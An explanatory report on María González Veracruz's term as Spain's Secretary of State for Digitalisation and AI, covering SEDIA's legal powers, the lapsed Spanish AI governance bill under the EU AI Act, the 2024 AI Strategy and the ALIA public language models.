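# María González Veracruz as Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence

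## Her appointment and the powers of the office

María González Veracruz is a Spanish politician from Murcia and a member of the Socialist party (PSOE). Since 24 September 2024 she has headed the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), the part of Spain's digital ministry responsible for AI policy. In Spain, a Secretary of State ranks directly below a minister and runs a policy area but does not sit in the cabinet, so the post has little in common with the American one of the same name. Her main AI tasks have been to apply the EU AI Act, to carry out the government's 2024 AI Strategy for developing and spreading the technology, and to make the government's case on AI in public. The PSOE lost the general election of 29 November 2026, and she now serves under a caretaker government, which has limited powers until its successor takes over.

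### Office-holders and career

SEDIA has had three heads. Carme Artigas, who came from the data business, ran it from January 2020 to December 2023. Mayte Ledo took over on 9 January 2024. She was an economist who had managed costs and investments at the bank BBVA and then served as the digital minister's chief of staff, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Clara Mapelli y Mayte Ledo, nuevas secretarias de Estado* (2024). Óscar López replaced José Luis Escrivá as minister in early September 2024, and María González Veracruz replaced Ledo later that month, after Ledo had served eight and a half months.

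López proposed González Veracruz for the post, and on 24 September 2024 the cabinet discussed the proposal and the King signed the appointment (*Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre*, 2024, in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, or BOE). Since 4 October 2022 she had been Secretary of State for Telecommunications and Digital Infrastructure, a post of equal rank for which Nadia Calviño, then first vice-president and economy minister, had proposed her (BOE, *Real Decreto 832/2022, de 4 de octubre*, 2022). She still held that post when Artigas left the digitalisation and AI role at the end of 2023. Antonio Hernando, until then deputy head of the prime minister's office, took over her old job.

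González Veracruz trained as a scientist. The fullest account of her training is *María González Veracruz*, her speaker biography on the site of 4YFN, a Barcelona start-up fair. She earned a degree in biochemistry at the University of Murcia and spent four years researching molecular genetics, partly there and partly in Leipzig. She also completed doctoral courses, though the biography mentions no doctorate. She then won a permanent post teaching physics and chemistry at secondary school.

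She was also active in politics, at first in the Socialist Youth. She entered the regional parliament of Murcia in May 2007 and sat in the national Congress from 2011 to 2019, where she worked on science and new technologies, among other subjects. Between 2008 and 2016 she served on three of the PSOE's federal executive committees. Her areas there included science, innovation, new technologies and online networks, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *María González Veracruz y Antonio Hernando, nuevos secretarios de Estado* (2024). After leaving Congress she went back to teaching until Calviño brought her into government.

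Her two years in telecommunications coincided with a large rise in public spending on digitalisation. During that time she promoted, and then chaired, the Spanish Society for Technological Transformation (SETT), a state-owned business entity. The word "promoted" comes from her 4YFN speaker biography, and such biographies usually come from the speaker's own office, so the word is best treated as her version of events. Neither biography mentions any work in machine learning. She came to the post with a scientist's education, a decade of parliamentary work touching on technology, and recent experience running a secretariat of state in the same ministry.

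### What SEDIA can decide

Her powers are based on *Real Decreto 210/2024, de 27 de febrero* (BOE, 2024), which sets out the ministry's structure and which the government amended in November 2024. The ministry has three secretariats of state. One deals with telecommunications and digital infrastructure, another with the civil service, and hers, SEDIA, with the digital economy and society, including AI. Three directorates-general report to SEDIA: one for digital services and audiovisual media, one for artificial intelligence and one for data.

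Article 2 of the decree places all of this under the "superior direction" of the minister. It also refers to article 62 of Law 40/2015, the general law on how the Spanish state is organised. Under that article, a Secretary of State is directly responsible for carrying out government policy in one field and answers to the minister for the results. She may appoint and dismiss deputy directors-general, sign contracts in her area and award grants from her secretariat's own budget, within limits the minister sets.

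SEDIA draws up its own budget, tracks how its units spend it and manages its contracts. It also runs grant programmes. Officials in the Subdirectorate-General for Aid process applications, and an evaluation committee determines which applicants should receive money. The officials then draft the awards and send them to whoever has authority to sign. Afterwards they check recipients' accounts and certify that the work was done, and they can open proceedings to recover the money if it was not. Grants that the national budget reserves for a named recipient follow a different procedure. A temporary unit inside SEDIA monitors the investments under Spain's EU-financed Recovery Plan.

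The decree also makes SEDIA responsible for drafting national strategies on digital transformation up to 2030 and for designing and leading large strategic projects. The strategies become government policy only when the cabinet adopts them.

Nine weeks after her appointment, the government reorganised SEDIA. Although it was her own department, she could not do this herself, because only a cabinet decree can create a directorate-general. The cabinet used *Real Decreto 1185/2024, de 28 de noviembre* (BOE, 2024), which amended both the decree on the digital ministry and the one that sets the outline of every ministry. Among other changes, it created the directorate-general for digital services and audiovisual media. The stated aim was to fit SEDIA to the needs of the technology sector and to Spain's European commitments (esmartcity.es, 2024). The new structure became law when the gazette published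 the decree on 29 November.

SEDIA fills the posts inside that structure itself. On 8 September 2026 it advertised the post of deputy director for digital society in the same directorate-general. It held interviews on 25 September and on 1 October chose a senior civil servant from the Interior Ministry for a renewable term of up to five years. The details are in *Digitalización e IA adjudica la Subdirección General para la Sociedad Digital* (2026), from BOE sin paja, a plain-language digest of the gazette. SEDIA's resolution exhausted the administrative route, so a disappointed candidate cannot appeal to a higher official, even the minister, and has to go to court.

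The cabinet creates the post, and the Secretary of State appoints someone to it. Much of AI policy follows the same pattern, which limits how much can be credited to her personally. Her officials may well draft a royal decree on AI, but the minister has to propose it and the cabinet has to approve it.

The cabinet also cannot create new penalties or restrictions on rights without an act of parliament. The AI governance bill, which the government sent to Congress in 2026, is a draft organic law, the Spanish category for laws that touch fundamental rights. It therefore needs an absolute majority in Congress, 176 of 350 deputies, in a vote on the whole text. The EU AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in Spain without any Spanish law to adopt it. Changing it requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where Spain is one of 27 governments. SEDIA coordinates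 Spain's position on digital matters and represents the country in the EU and other forums, together with the foreign ministry.

### AESIA and Red.es

Two public bodies close to SEDIA do work that is easily confused with hers. AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, is based in A Coruña and is legally separate from the ministry. It has its own governing council, whose chair fills the agency's senior posts. On 28 October 2026, for instance, the chair appointed a deputy director for certification after a competition that opened on 12 September, as BOE sin paja's *La Agencia de IA y la Abogacía del Estado cierran sus procesos* (2026) explains.

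Under the statute that the cabinet approved for AESIA in August 2023, the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI chairs the agency's council, while a director manages the agency day to day. The official responsible for promoting AI in Spain therefore also presides over the agency that supervises it. She does not necessarily decide individual cases, but anyone judging AESIA's independence has to take her dual role into account.

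Red.es is a public business entity that manages the .es internet domain and pays out many of the ministry's digitalisation grants. According to 4YFN, whoever holds the SEDIA post also presides over Red.es, which gives González Veracruz a second channel for spending besides SEDIA's own budget. She can therefore be responsible for the policy behind a Red.es programme even when the contract doesn't name SEDIA.

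### What she inherited and what began under her

Much of the work González Veracruz took on in September 2024 was already under way. Artigas had led the final negotiations on the EU AI Act for the member governments in late 2023, when Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, and AESIA was also created during her tenure. Ledo headed SEDIA when the 2024 AI Strategy came out in May 2024 and when the Act entered into force that August, though most of the Act's duties were to apply only later.

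González Veracruz therefore inherited a law that Spain still had to apply, an agency that had yet to start supervising, and a strategy with most of its money unspent. She also inherited the plan for ALIA, the publicly funded family of language models in Spanish and the country's co-official languages, and the models came out during her term. Since others had settled the design of all four, it is fair to judge her on how well and how fast SEDIA carried them out.

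The two initiatives that began under her are the November 2024 reorganisation and the AI governance bill, which is much more important. The bill took shape and went to Congress while she was in charge of SEDIA. She shares responsibility for its content as well as its delivery with the minister who proposed it and the cabinet that approved it.

### After the election of November 2026

In mid-October 2026 the PSOE in Murcia put her at the top of its list for Congress (elDiario.es, *María González Veracruz e Irene Jódar Pérez, cabezas de lista del PSRM*, 2026). This was a proposal that the party was due to ratify on 17 October (Zahinos González, *El PSOE de Murcia sitúa a María González al frente*, 2026). She was still the party's candidate on election night, when she appeared beside Francisco Lucas, the regional leader, at the Socialist headquarters in Murcia.

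With almost 90% of the vote counted, the conservative People's Party (PP) had come first nationally and reached an absolute majority together with the hard-right Vox, while the PSOE had lost ground (Europa Press, *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox*, 2026). Pedro Sánchez resigned as leader of the PSOE but remains acting prime minister until parliament elects a successor.

Spanish law limits a caretaker government to the "ordinary dispatch of public business", a statutory phrase quoted in RTVE's *¿Qué competencias tiene el Gobierno en funciones?* (2026). It may go further only in urgent cases or for reasons of general interest, which it must justify. It may not approve a national budget bill or send any other bill to parliament. SEDIA's officials can therefore keep processing grants, managing contracts and applying existing rules, but any new AI legislation has to wait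 for the next cabinet.

González Veracruz appears to be still in post. Secretaries of state are appointed and removed by royal decree, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign of a decree removing her. Incoming ministers normally choose their own secretaries of state, so she is unlikely to stay long once a PP government takes office.

Her seat in Congress is nearly certain, though not yet official. Murcia elects ten deputies, according to *Diputados por Murcia* on the parliamentary vote-tracking site Es la hora de la verdad. The PP won four of those seats and the left-wing Frente Amplio won none (Reche, 2026, *El PSOE resiste como segunda fuerza en la Región de Murcia*). With every ballot counted, the PSOE and Vox had the same number of seats, according to the headline of Europa Press' *En la Región, con el 100% escrutado, PP mantiene su fortaleza* (2026), which means three each unless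 a smaller party took a seat. The Socialists won more than 228,270 votes in the region, according to Lucas in El Español's *Lucas da las "gracias" a las "más de 228.270 personas* (2026), and finished just ahead of Vox.

Spain uses closed lists for Congress and fills a party's seats in the order of the names, so the first Socialist seat in Murcia goes to her. However, the electoral authorities proclaim the results only from 8 December, according to Europa Press' *Así se realizará el recuento de los votos del 29N* (2026), so she cannot appear on an official list of deputies before then.

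## Applying the EU AI Act in Spain

The EU AI Act binds companies and public bodies in Spain directly, but no Spanish law yet allows a Spanish authority to fine anyone for breaking it. The government drafted the AI governance bill to fill that gap. The bill reached Congress in June 2026 and lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October.

### What the Act leaves to each country

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide school admissions, are legal only if their makers and users meet strict requirements. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act requires only that people be told AI is involved, and it sets no requirements for tools such as spam filters.

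These rules are the same across the EU, but enforcement is mostly national. Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a dossier that parliamentary researchers produced in August and that shares its title with the bill, sets out what each country must do. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems, and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the outside bodies that certify them. It must give both enough staff and money, and report on these resources to the European Commission every two years. It must also write its own rules on inspections and penalties, within the Act's maximum fines, and run a regulatory sandbox, alone or with other countries.

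The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for AI in the largest online platforms. The AI Office therefore usually handles complaints about a big developer's own chatbot. This leaves AESIA mainly with the more specialised software that employers, schools and public services buy.

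### The timetable after the omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act and two other laws, postponed them. The legislators said the delay was mainly because the technical standards that companies need and the national authorities were late. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By then, Spain's own bill had been in Congress for seven weeks.

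| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, on AI for sexual deepfakes and for child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment, education and credit |
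| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design. The maker can even keep selling new copies. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

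The Spanish government takes credit for the two new bans. *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, a set of slides issued by the prime minister's office (La Moncloa) on 26 May 2026, labels both as Spanish initiatives in the omnibus. The omnibus itself does not credit any country.

The first ban covers realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the second covers child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the law by selling a system meant to produce either kind of material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system to produce such material. The bans therefore do not outlaw image generators in general.

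### From draft to dissolution

The cabinet first discussed a draft of the AI governance bill in March 2025. The government then consulted citizens, companies, civil society groups, judges and academics, and the cabinet approved the final version on 26 May 2026. On 8 June the governing board of Congress sent it to the economy committee and gave deputies until 30 June to propose amendments. The full text is in the parliamentary gazette under the title *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

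Only three provisions of the bill had to be organic law: the penalties for police who misuse live biometric identification in public places, a penalty for using such identification on recordings without permission, and a change to the electoral law. The first two affect fundamental rights, and the constitution also requires an organic law for the electoral system. The rest was ordinary law, including the choice of supervisors and nearly all the fines. Because the government put everything in one bill, the whole package needed an absolute majority in Congress.

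Parliament was dissolved before that vote, so every pending bill lapsed. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills pending at the dissolution, and González Senosiain points out in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (2026) that the AI bill was one of those that lapsed. The next parliament can debate a lapsed bill only if someone tables it again and it goes through every stage from the start. A caretaker government cannot send a replacement, so the next cabinet will have to decide whether to revive, rewrite or drop the text.

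Other countries were also late, but some had made more progress. Germany passed its law, already adapted to the omnibus, on 28 July 2026. Ireland named its authorities by regulation in July 2025 and left penalties to a bill that its government introduced in June 2026. France and Italy were still working on their laws when the Congreso de los Diputados dossier was published in August. If Spain had followed Ireland's approach, the designation of most supervisors might have survived the dissolution.

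### Who would have supervised what

The bill spread supervision across existing bodies and gave AESIA whatever no one else covered.

| Supervisor | Main areas under the bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Employment, education, critical infrastructure, most essential services and elections; transparency duties; the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring and reading emotions at work or school |
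| Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) and its regional counterparts | Biometric identification outside policing, courts and elections; migration and borders; the bans on mass collection of face images and on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data |
| General Council of the Judiciary, the judges' governing body | Courts and policing; the bans on predicting crime from personal profiles and on most live biometric identification in public |
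| Bank of Spain and CNMV, the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms that each supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product regulators | AI in products such as medical devices |

SEDIA's directorate-general for AI would have become the main notifying authority, with power to penalise certification bodies. SEDIA would also have proposed to the cabinet who should supervise any newly banned practice, and AESIA would have supervised it until the cabinet decided.

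Under the bill, a company could easily have faced several supervisors at once. The government argues in the preamble that each field needs its own expertise and that the Act itself requires particularly independent supervisors for policing, borders and justice. To ease the problem, the bill would have let people send any complaint to AESIA, which would have had ten working days to pass it to the right body. An authority whose decision affected another's field would have had to ask for that body's opinion first. A joint committee under AESIA would have promoted common criteria, though its decisions would not have bound the judges' council or the independent regulators.

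### AI in public bodies

Every body in the central state's public sector would have had to appoint an AI delegate, a permanent employee who knows both the technology and the law. The delegate would have drawn up internal policies, helped the organisation comply, and advised on assessments of bias and of risks to fundamental rights. In its slides, La Moncloa also asked delegates to help launch new AI projects in their ministries, so the same person would have both promoted AI projects and checked them.

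The state would also have kept an inventory of the AI systems it uses in electronic administrative procedures. Broad exceptions covered defence, national security, cybersecurity and systems that detect benefit fraud, and a separate clause kept the workings of tax-fraud systems secret. The government says publicity would help people evade the checks, but these systems are among the most likely to put a citizen under suspicion. The delegates and the inventory would not have covered regional or local government, because the regions have the right to organise their own administrations.

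If a public body broke the rules, the supervisor would have declared the breach, issued a warning and ordered corrections, but could not have imposed a fine. The officials involved could have faced disciplinary proceedings. The Act lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies. A fair argument for the exemption is that a fine on a ministry would mostly move public money between accounts. The argument against it is that police forces, border services and welfare offices run some of the most sensitive systems, and a warning is a light penalty.

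### The penalties

The Act caps fines at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, 15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and 7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For larger companies, the cap is whichever figure is higher.

The bill applied the 7% tier to banned practices and the 3% tier only to failing to report a serious incident. It moved most other breaches by makers of high-risk systems down to the 1% tier, including selling a system that fails the safety requirements. The government's slides, however, listed the 3% figure beside high-risk systems in general, which made the bill's penalties look tougher than they were.

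In the preamble, the government defends its tiers as proportionate and within the Act's limits. It is debatable, though, whether a country may set a maximum so far below the Act's own. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to 3% of their turnover for any breach of the Act, so it could take three times as large a share of a company's turnover as Spain could for the same breach.

The bill would also have cut a company's fine by 25% if it admitted the breach and by another 25% if it paid before the final decision, halving the fine if it did both. It would have let supervisors order a company to withdraw or switch off a system that had caused a serious incident.

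The bill's list of offences also left out the two bans that Spain says it promoted. The list named the original banned practices individually, and the EU had not yet adopted the two new bans when the bill went to Congress. Deputies would have had to add them before AESIA could fine anyone for selling a "nudification" app.

### An example: a CV-screening tool

A hypothetical Spanish firm with 200 employees and a worldwide turnover of 40 million euros sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk fields, and under the bill AESIA would have supervised the firm.

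Before selling the tool, the firm has to:

- manage its risks, and check the training data for bias, such as a tendency to mark women down because past employers hired fewer of them;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it;
- run a quality management system;
- assess whether the tool complies, sign a declaration that it does, and register it in an EU database.

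The firm can do the assessment itself, because among the listed high-risk fields only biometric systems may need an outside certifier. It can also use a simplified documentation form. After launch, it must keep records and report serious incidents.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027. They do not apply if the firm launches the tool before then and never significantly changes it, unless the tool is meant for public authorities. In that case, the firm has until August 2030 to comply.

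A 2021 Spanish law entitles workers' representatives to know the rules behind any algorithm that affects hiring or working conditions. Since 5 October 2026, companies have also had to explain in writing the algorithms involved in decisions about each person's employment, according to González Senosiain.

The maximum fine depends on the size of the firm. For a breach of the high-risk duties, the Act sets it at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies. EU rules generally define these as firms with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of no more than 50 million euros. Such a firm with a turnover of 40 million euros could be fined at most 1.2 million. Under the bill, the maximum would usually have been a third of that.

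| Type of breach under the bill | General maximum (whichever is higher) | Maximum for this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice, such as adding a feature that reads employees' emotions | €35 million or 7% | €2.8 million |
| Failing to report a serious incident | €15 million or 3% | €1.2 million |
| Most other breaches, such as skipping the compliance assessment | €7.5 million or 1% | €400,000 |
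| Minor breaches, such as leaving out contact details | €500,000 or 0.5% | €200,000 |

With both discounts, a fine of 400,000 euros would have come down to 200,000.

If the firm had 300 employees, it would no longer count as small or medium-sized, and the bill's maximum fine for most breaches would have risen to 7.5 million euros. But the omnibus extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps", the next size up, for everything except banned practices. The Act would therefore have overridden the bill and capped the fine at 1.2 million euros.

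AESIA cannot currently fine the firm because the high-risk duties have not started and the law that would have set the fines does not exist.

### What AESIA can do without the law

AESIA still exists under its 2023 statute. It can advise companies, publish guidance and work with those that cooperate. It cannot fine anyone under the EU AI Act, because fines require an act of parliament, as the government acknowledges in the bill's preamble. AESIA's legal position is also weaker if a company refuses an inspection or an order to withdraw a product. The AI Act gives the powers to inspect and order withdrawals to the authorities that each country designates, and the bill would have made the designation and given AESIA's inspectors official authority.

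The lapse matters most for the bans, which already apply. A company that sells a banned system in Spain breaks EU law, but AESIA cannot punish it. Under other laws, the AEPD can still act if the company misuses personal data, the labour inspectorate if an employer breaks employment law, and prosecutors if there is a crime. The duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027, so a new government would have more time to pass a law covering them.

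AESIA has imposed no fines under the Act because it had no power to, so staff numbers, budget, inspections and published guidance are better measures of its work. The report on resources that Spain must send the Commission every two years should cover staff and budget. The agency was still filling senior posts in October 2026.

To make AESIA more independent, the bill gave the government six months to propose a new legal form for the agency, with a ban on instructions from any public or private body, transparent appointment of managers, fixed terms and limited grounds for dismissal. AESIA would not have supervised AI in elections until that reform took effect. The government evidently thought the present arrangement, in which the Secretary of State chairs the agency's council, did not make AESIA independent enough for at least that task. The commitment lapsed with the bill, and the arrangement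 remains.

The bill would also have had AESIA supervise AI in place of any product regulator that lacked the staff, money or expertise, until that regulator was ready. This would have protected the public from gaps in supervision, but it could have added to AESIA's workload at short notice.

### The sandbox

Spain began work on its sandbox before the Act was final. In November 2023, ten months before González Veracruz took over SEDIA, a decree set up a controlled environment in which companies could test their systems against the Commission's proposal for the Act. The bill would have repealed that decree and made AESIA responsible for a new sandbox that met the final rules. The bill lapsed, so the decree has not been repealed, but it refers to a text that the EU has since changed twice, first in the final Act and then in the omnibus.

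In a sandbox under the Act, a company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system. The authority then supervises the tests, helps identify risks to safety and fundamental rights, and explains how the law applies. In its slides, La Moncloa promised that sandboxes would shorten the time to market and eliminate regulatory risk. A shorter time to market is plausible, at least for small firms that cannot afford much legal advice. The promise to eliminate regulatory risk goes too far, since a system can pass its tests and still fail with real users, or change after an update.

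The bill would have required the authority in charge of each sandbox to publish an annual report. Such reports would help readers judge the programme if they showed how many systems went through it, what faults the tests found, and how many participating companies then put a compliant product on the market.

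## Carrying out the AI Strategy and building public language models

The cabinet adopted the 2024 AI Strategy while Mayte Ledo headed SEDIA, leaving González Veracruz to carry out plans worth about 1.5 billion euros. Most of the money was for helping small firms use AI and for investing in technology companies. Less than 1% was for ALIA, the family of public language models. During her term, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) has released an ALIA model with 40 billion parameters, the learned numerical values that determine a model's output. The model is smaller than the government planned, and although anyone can download it, few people seem to have done so.

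### What the Strategy promised

The Strategy updated a 2020 plan that generative AI had made outdated. *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024) has three aims: to build up the computing power, data, models and skills that AI needs; to spread its use in government and business; and to keep it transparent and respectful of rights. The work is divided into eight lines of action.

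| Line of action | Main commitments | Planned money |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | Upgrade the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer; open 20% of capacity to industry | €60–95 million |
| Data centres | Planning rules and a sustainability label | No sum listed |
| Language models | Text collections, ALIA models and a public platform for testing them | €10.1 million |
| Skills | Scholarships and applied research | €160 million, plus a share of €300 million |
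| Public sector | An innovation laboratory and shared AI services | €21 million |
| Private sector | Grants and advice for small firms; investment in AI companies | €1,050 million, plus a share of the same €300 million |
| Cybersecurity | A new law and support for the industry | No sum listed |
| AESIA | A working agency by the end of 2024 | No sum listed |

These sums total slightly more than 1,600 million euros. On the day of adoption, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024) announced 1,500 million for 2024 and 2025, on top of 600 million that it had already mobilised. Some of the listed sums are maximums, which may explain the difference.

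The EU-financed Recovery Plan was to supply about 900 million. The shared 300 million was to come from the EU's regional development fund, partly to keep projects running after the Recovery Plan ended. The last 400 million was a tenth of Next Tech, a fund that buys stakes in technology companies and in other investment funds.

### What reached small firms

The 1,500 million euros is the amount announced, which may differ from the amount committed through grants and contracts or the amount eventually paid. The Strategy's timetable does not cover commitments or payments, but it requires an annual progress report to the cabinet. Those reports are the natural place to look for totals.

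Work funded by the earlier 600 million euros was further along. That sum included 105 million for 217 projects that put AI into companies' daily work, with small and medium-sized firms receiving 69% of the project funding. The money predates González Veracruz's time in office, so it is weak evidence of her record.

For small firms, the Strategy set aside up to 350 million euros to add AI products to Kit Digital, an existing grant programme for digital tools. It set aside a further 300 million for Kit Consulting, which pays for advice on adopting AI. The ministry expected Kit Consulting to reach 15,000 firms, which works out to an average of at most 20,000 euros each.

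When González Veracruz visited the Murcian town of Lorca in July 2026, Kit Digital had awarded 1,560 grants there worth more than 7.5 million euros, according to PSOE Lorca's *María González Veracruz destaca en Lorca la inversión* (2026). The average grant was about 4,800 euros. The awards are commitments, and they cover digitalisation in general rather than AI alone. She said that some local firms had no webcam when the pandemic began and had since multiplied their sales thanks to digitalisation. That may be true, but measuring the programme's contribution would require comparing them with similar firms that got no grant.

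A better test is whether more firms use AI. The Strategy's baseline was that 11.8% of Spanish firms with at least ten employees used it, ranging from 9.4% of small firms to 41.2% of large ones. El Español (2026) reported that in November 2026 Jesús Herrero, the director general of Red.es, praised Spain's digital public services but warned of shortcomings in AI and skills. He was speaking for the PSOE during the campaign, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

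### Why a state would pay for a language model

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and most of the text behind the leading models is in English. In the Strategy, the ministry said that Spanish usually makes up less than 5% of the training text for large models, and argued that such models reflect Spanish culture and regional variants poorly. It wanted the share in ALIA to exceed 20%. Companies and public offices could also adapt an open model without paying for a licence, and check how BSC had trained it. González Veracruz also argues for the project on grounds of technological sovereignty.

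The case for public language models is stronger in Basque and Galician than in Spanish. Spanish has nearly 600 million speakers, so private developers have a commercial reason to serve them well. The smaller languages offer much less revenue and training text.

SEDIA leads the project, and BSC coordinates the technical work and trains the models. Research centres in the Basque Country, Galicia and Alicante help with data and tools. The Royal Spanish Academy and the academies of the other languages advise on correct usage, and the Catalan government supports the work through its own language-technology project, Aina. AESIA, whose council González Veracruz chairs, is responsible for validating the models.

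The regional share of the cost is still under negotiation. In April 2026 González Veracruz promised Senén Barro, who runs the Galician research centre CiTIUS, that ALIA would continue. The state has contributed 3.4 million euros to the Galician work so far, according to Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos* (2026). González Veracruz called the results a success and asked the Galician government to contribute too.

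### Gathering and weighting the text

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) collected the training text for ALIA-40b between April 2023 and April 2024, before González Veracruz took over SEDIA. BSC's *ALIA-40b Model Card*, the model's technical description, lists sources in 35 European languages and 92 programming languages. Most of the text came from the web. BSC added Spanish laws, parliamentary records, court orders and scientific papers, as well as specialist collections in Catalan, Basque and Galician.

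Software then removed duplicates, scored documents for quality and discarded those below 0.8. Another filter checked the largest web collection for harmful or adult material. BSC acknowledges that some offensive text and personal data probably remain.

Left in its natural proportions, the collection would have contained very little Basque or Galician. BSC therefore made the training process twice as likely to pick a document in Spanish, Catalan, Basque or Galician, and half as likely to pick computer code. The result was still mostly other languages:

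| Language | Share of training text after weighting |
|---|---|
| English | 39.31% |
| Spanish | 16.12% |
| Catalan | 1.97% |
| Galician | 0.31% |
| Basque | 0.24% |

Spanish thus has more than three times the share that the ministry considered usual, but it falls short of the 20% target. So do all four of Spain's languages in the table combined, at 18.6%. Doubling also has limits, because repeating a small collection adds no new facts or phrasing.

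### Training, tuning and release

BSC trained ALIA-40b from scratch on MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, using up to 2,048 graphics processors at once. The training text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely.

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced the model's release in January 2025. By then it had trained for more than eight months on 6.9 trillion tokens, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*. Training continued after the launch, and the main run reached about 9.2 trillion tokens after 1.6 passes through a collection of 2.4 trillion and two through a revised collection of 2.68 trillion. Later rounds with selected text and longer documents brought the total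 to 9.83 trillion.

The result was a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer a question. Turning it into an assistant took two more stages, which Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606* describes:

1. In instruction tuning, the model learned from about 714,000 example conversations. Some 46% were in English, 19% in Spanish, 12% in Catalan and 8% each in Basque and Galician.
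2. In alignment, it learned from about 70,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Training made the better answer more likely. About a quarter of the prompts concerned safety, in 12 categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, generated many of the example conversations and judged which answers were better. This is a cheap way to produce training material in languages that have little of it. But Spain's public model therefore got part of its behaviour from a foreign one, which weakens any claim to complete independence.

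BSC publishes the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. It has also released training scripts and the tuning data, but not the full collection of text used to train the base model. BSC warns that the assistant is a research product offered "as-is", with no guarantee that it suits commercial use or complies with regulation. A town hall that puts it into service has to check this itself.

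The releases are later and smaller than planned. The Strategy scheduled the first models for summer 2024 and their instruction-tuned versions for the end of that year. It planned sizes of 7, 22, 40 and 70 billion parameters, then 170 billion once the upgraded MareNostrum 5 was running. *Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies, Llop and colleagues, 2025) presents models of 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters under BSC's own name for the family, Salamandra. Successive versions of the 40-billion assistant are numbered 2512, 2601, 2605 and 2606, which appear to stand for the year and month. The latest has improved instruction-following and safety.

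### How well it performs

BSC tested the base model with questions that people had written, translated or checked, and gave it five solved examples before each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests and the score that guessing would produce. A dash means BSC reported no result.

| Test | Guessing | Spanish | Catalan | Basque | Galician | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
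| Choosing the right ending to a story | 50 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 72.2 | – | 83.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 33 | 50.4 | 50.7 | 45.9 | – | 57.0 |
| Recognising a paraphrase | 50 | 63.8 | 67.5 | – | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| Elementary science questions | 25 | – | 41.6 | – | 36.6 | 38.4 |

Catalan has an eighth as much training text as Spanish but scores about as well, probably because the two languages are so similar. Basque, which is unrelated to the others, scores lower on both tests that include it. English usually scores highest.

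These scores cannot show whether Spain could have got the same quality by adapting someone else's model. Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues call the Salamandra family "competitive" with open-source models of similar size, but that is the developers' own assessment. The ALIA-40b model cards give no scores for rival models. A fair comparison would test ALIA and open-weight models of about the same size and date, such as Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, on the same questions in all of Spain's languages.

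Translation is easier to compare because teams in WMT25, an international exercise, translate the same texts. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025) describes the models BSC entered. The ALIA project funded that work.

The latest assistant's scores depend heavily on how it is assessed. Human assessors gave it 86 out of 100 for following instructions and 97 for keeping track of a conversation, but each test had only 20 examples. An OpenAI open-weight model acting as judge gave it 69 and 59 on larger sets. For producing data in JSON, a format that other software can read, the assistant scored 62 on a standard benchmark and 18 with the AI judge. An office that wants to turn citizens' letters into database entries should run its own trial first.

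### Safety and bias

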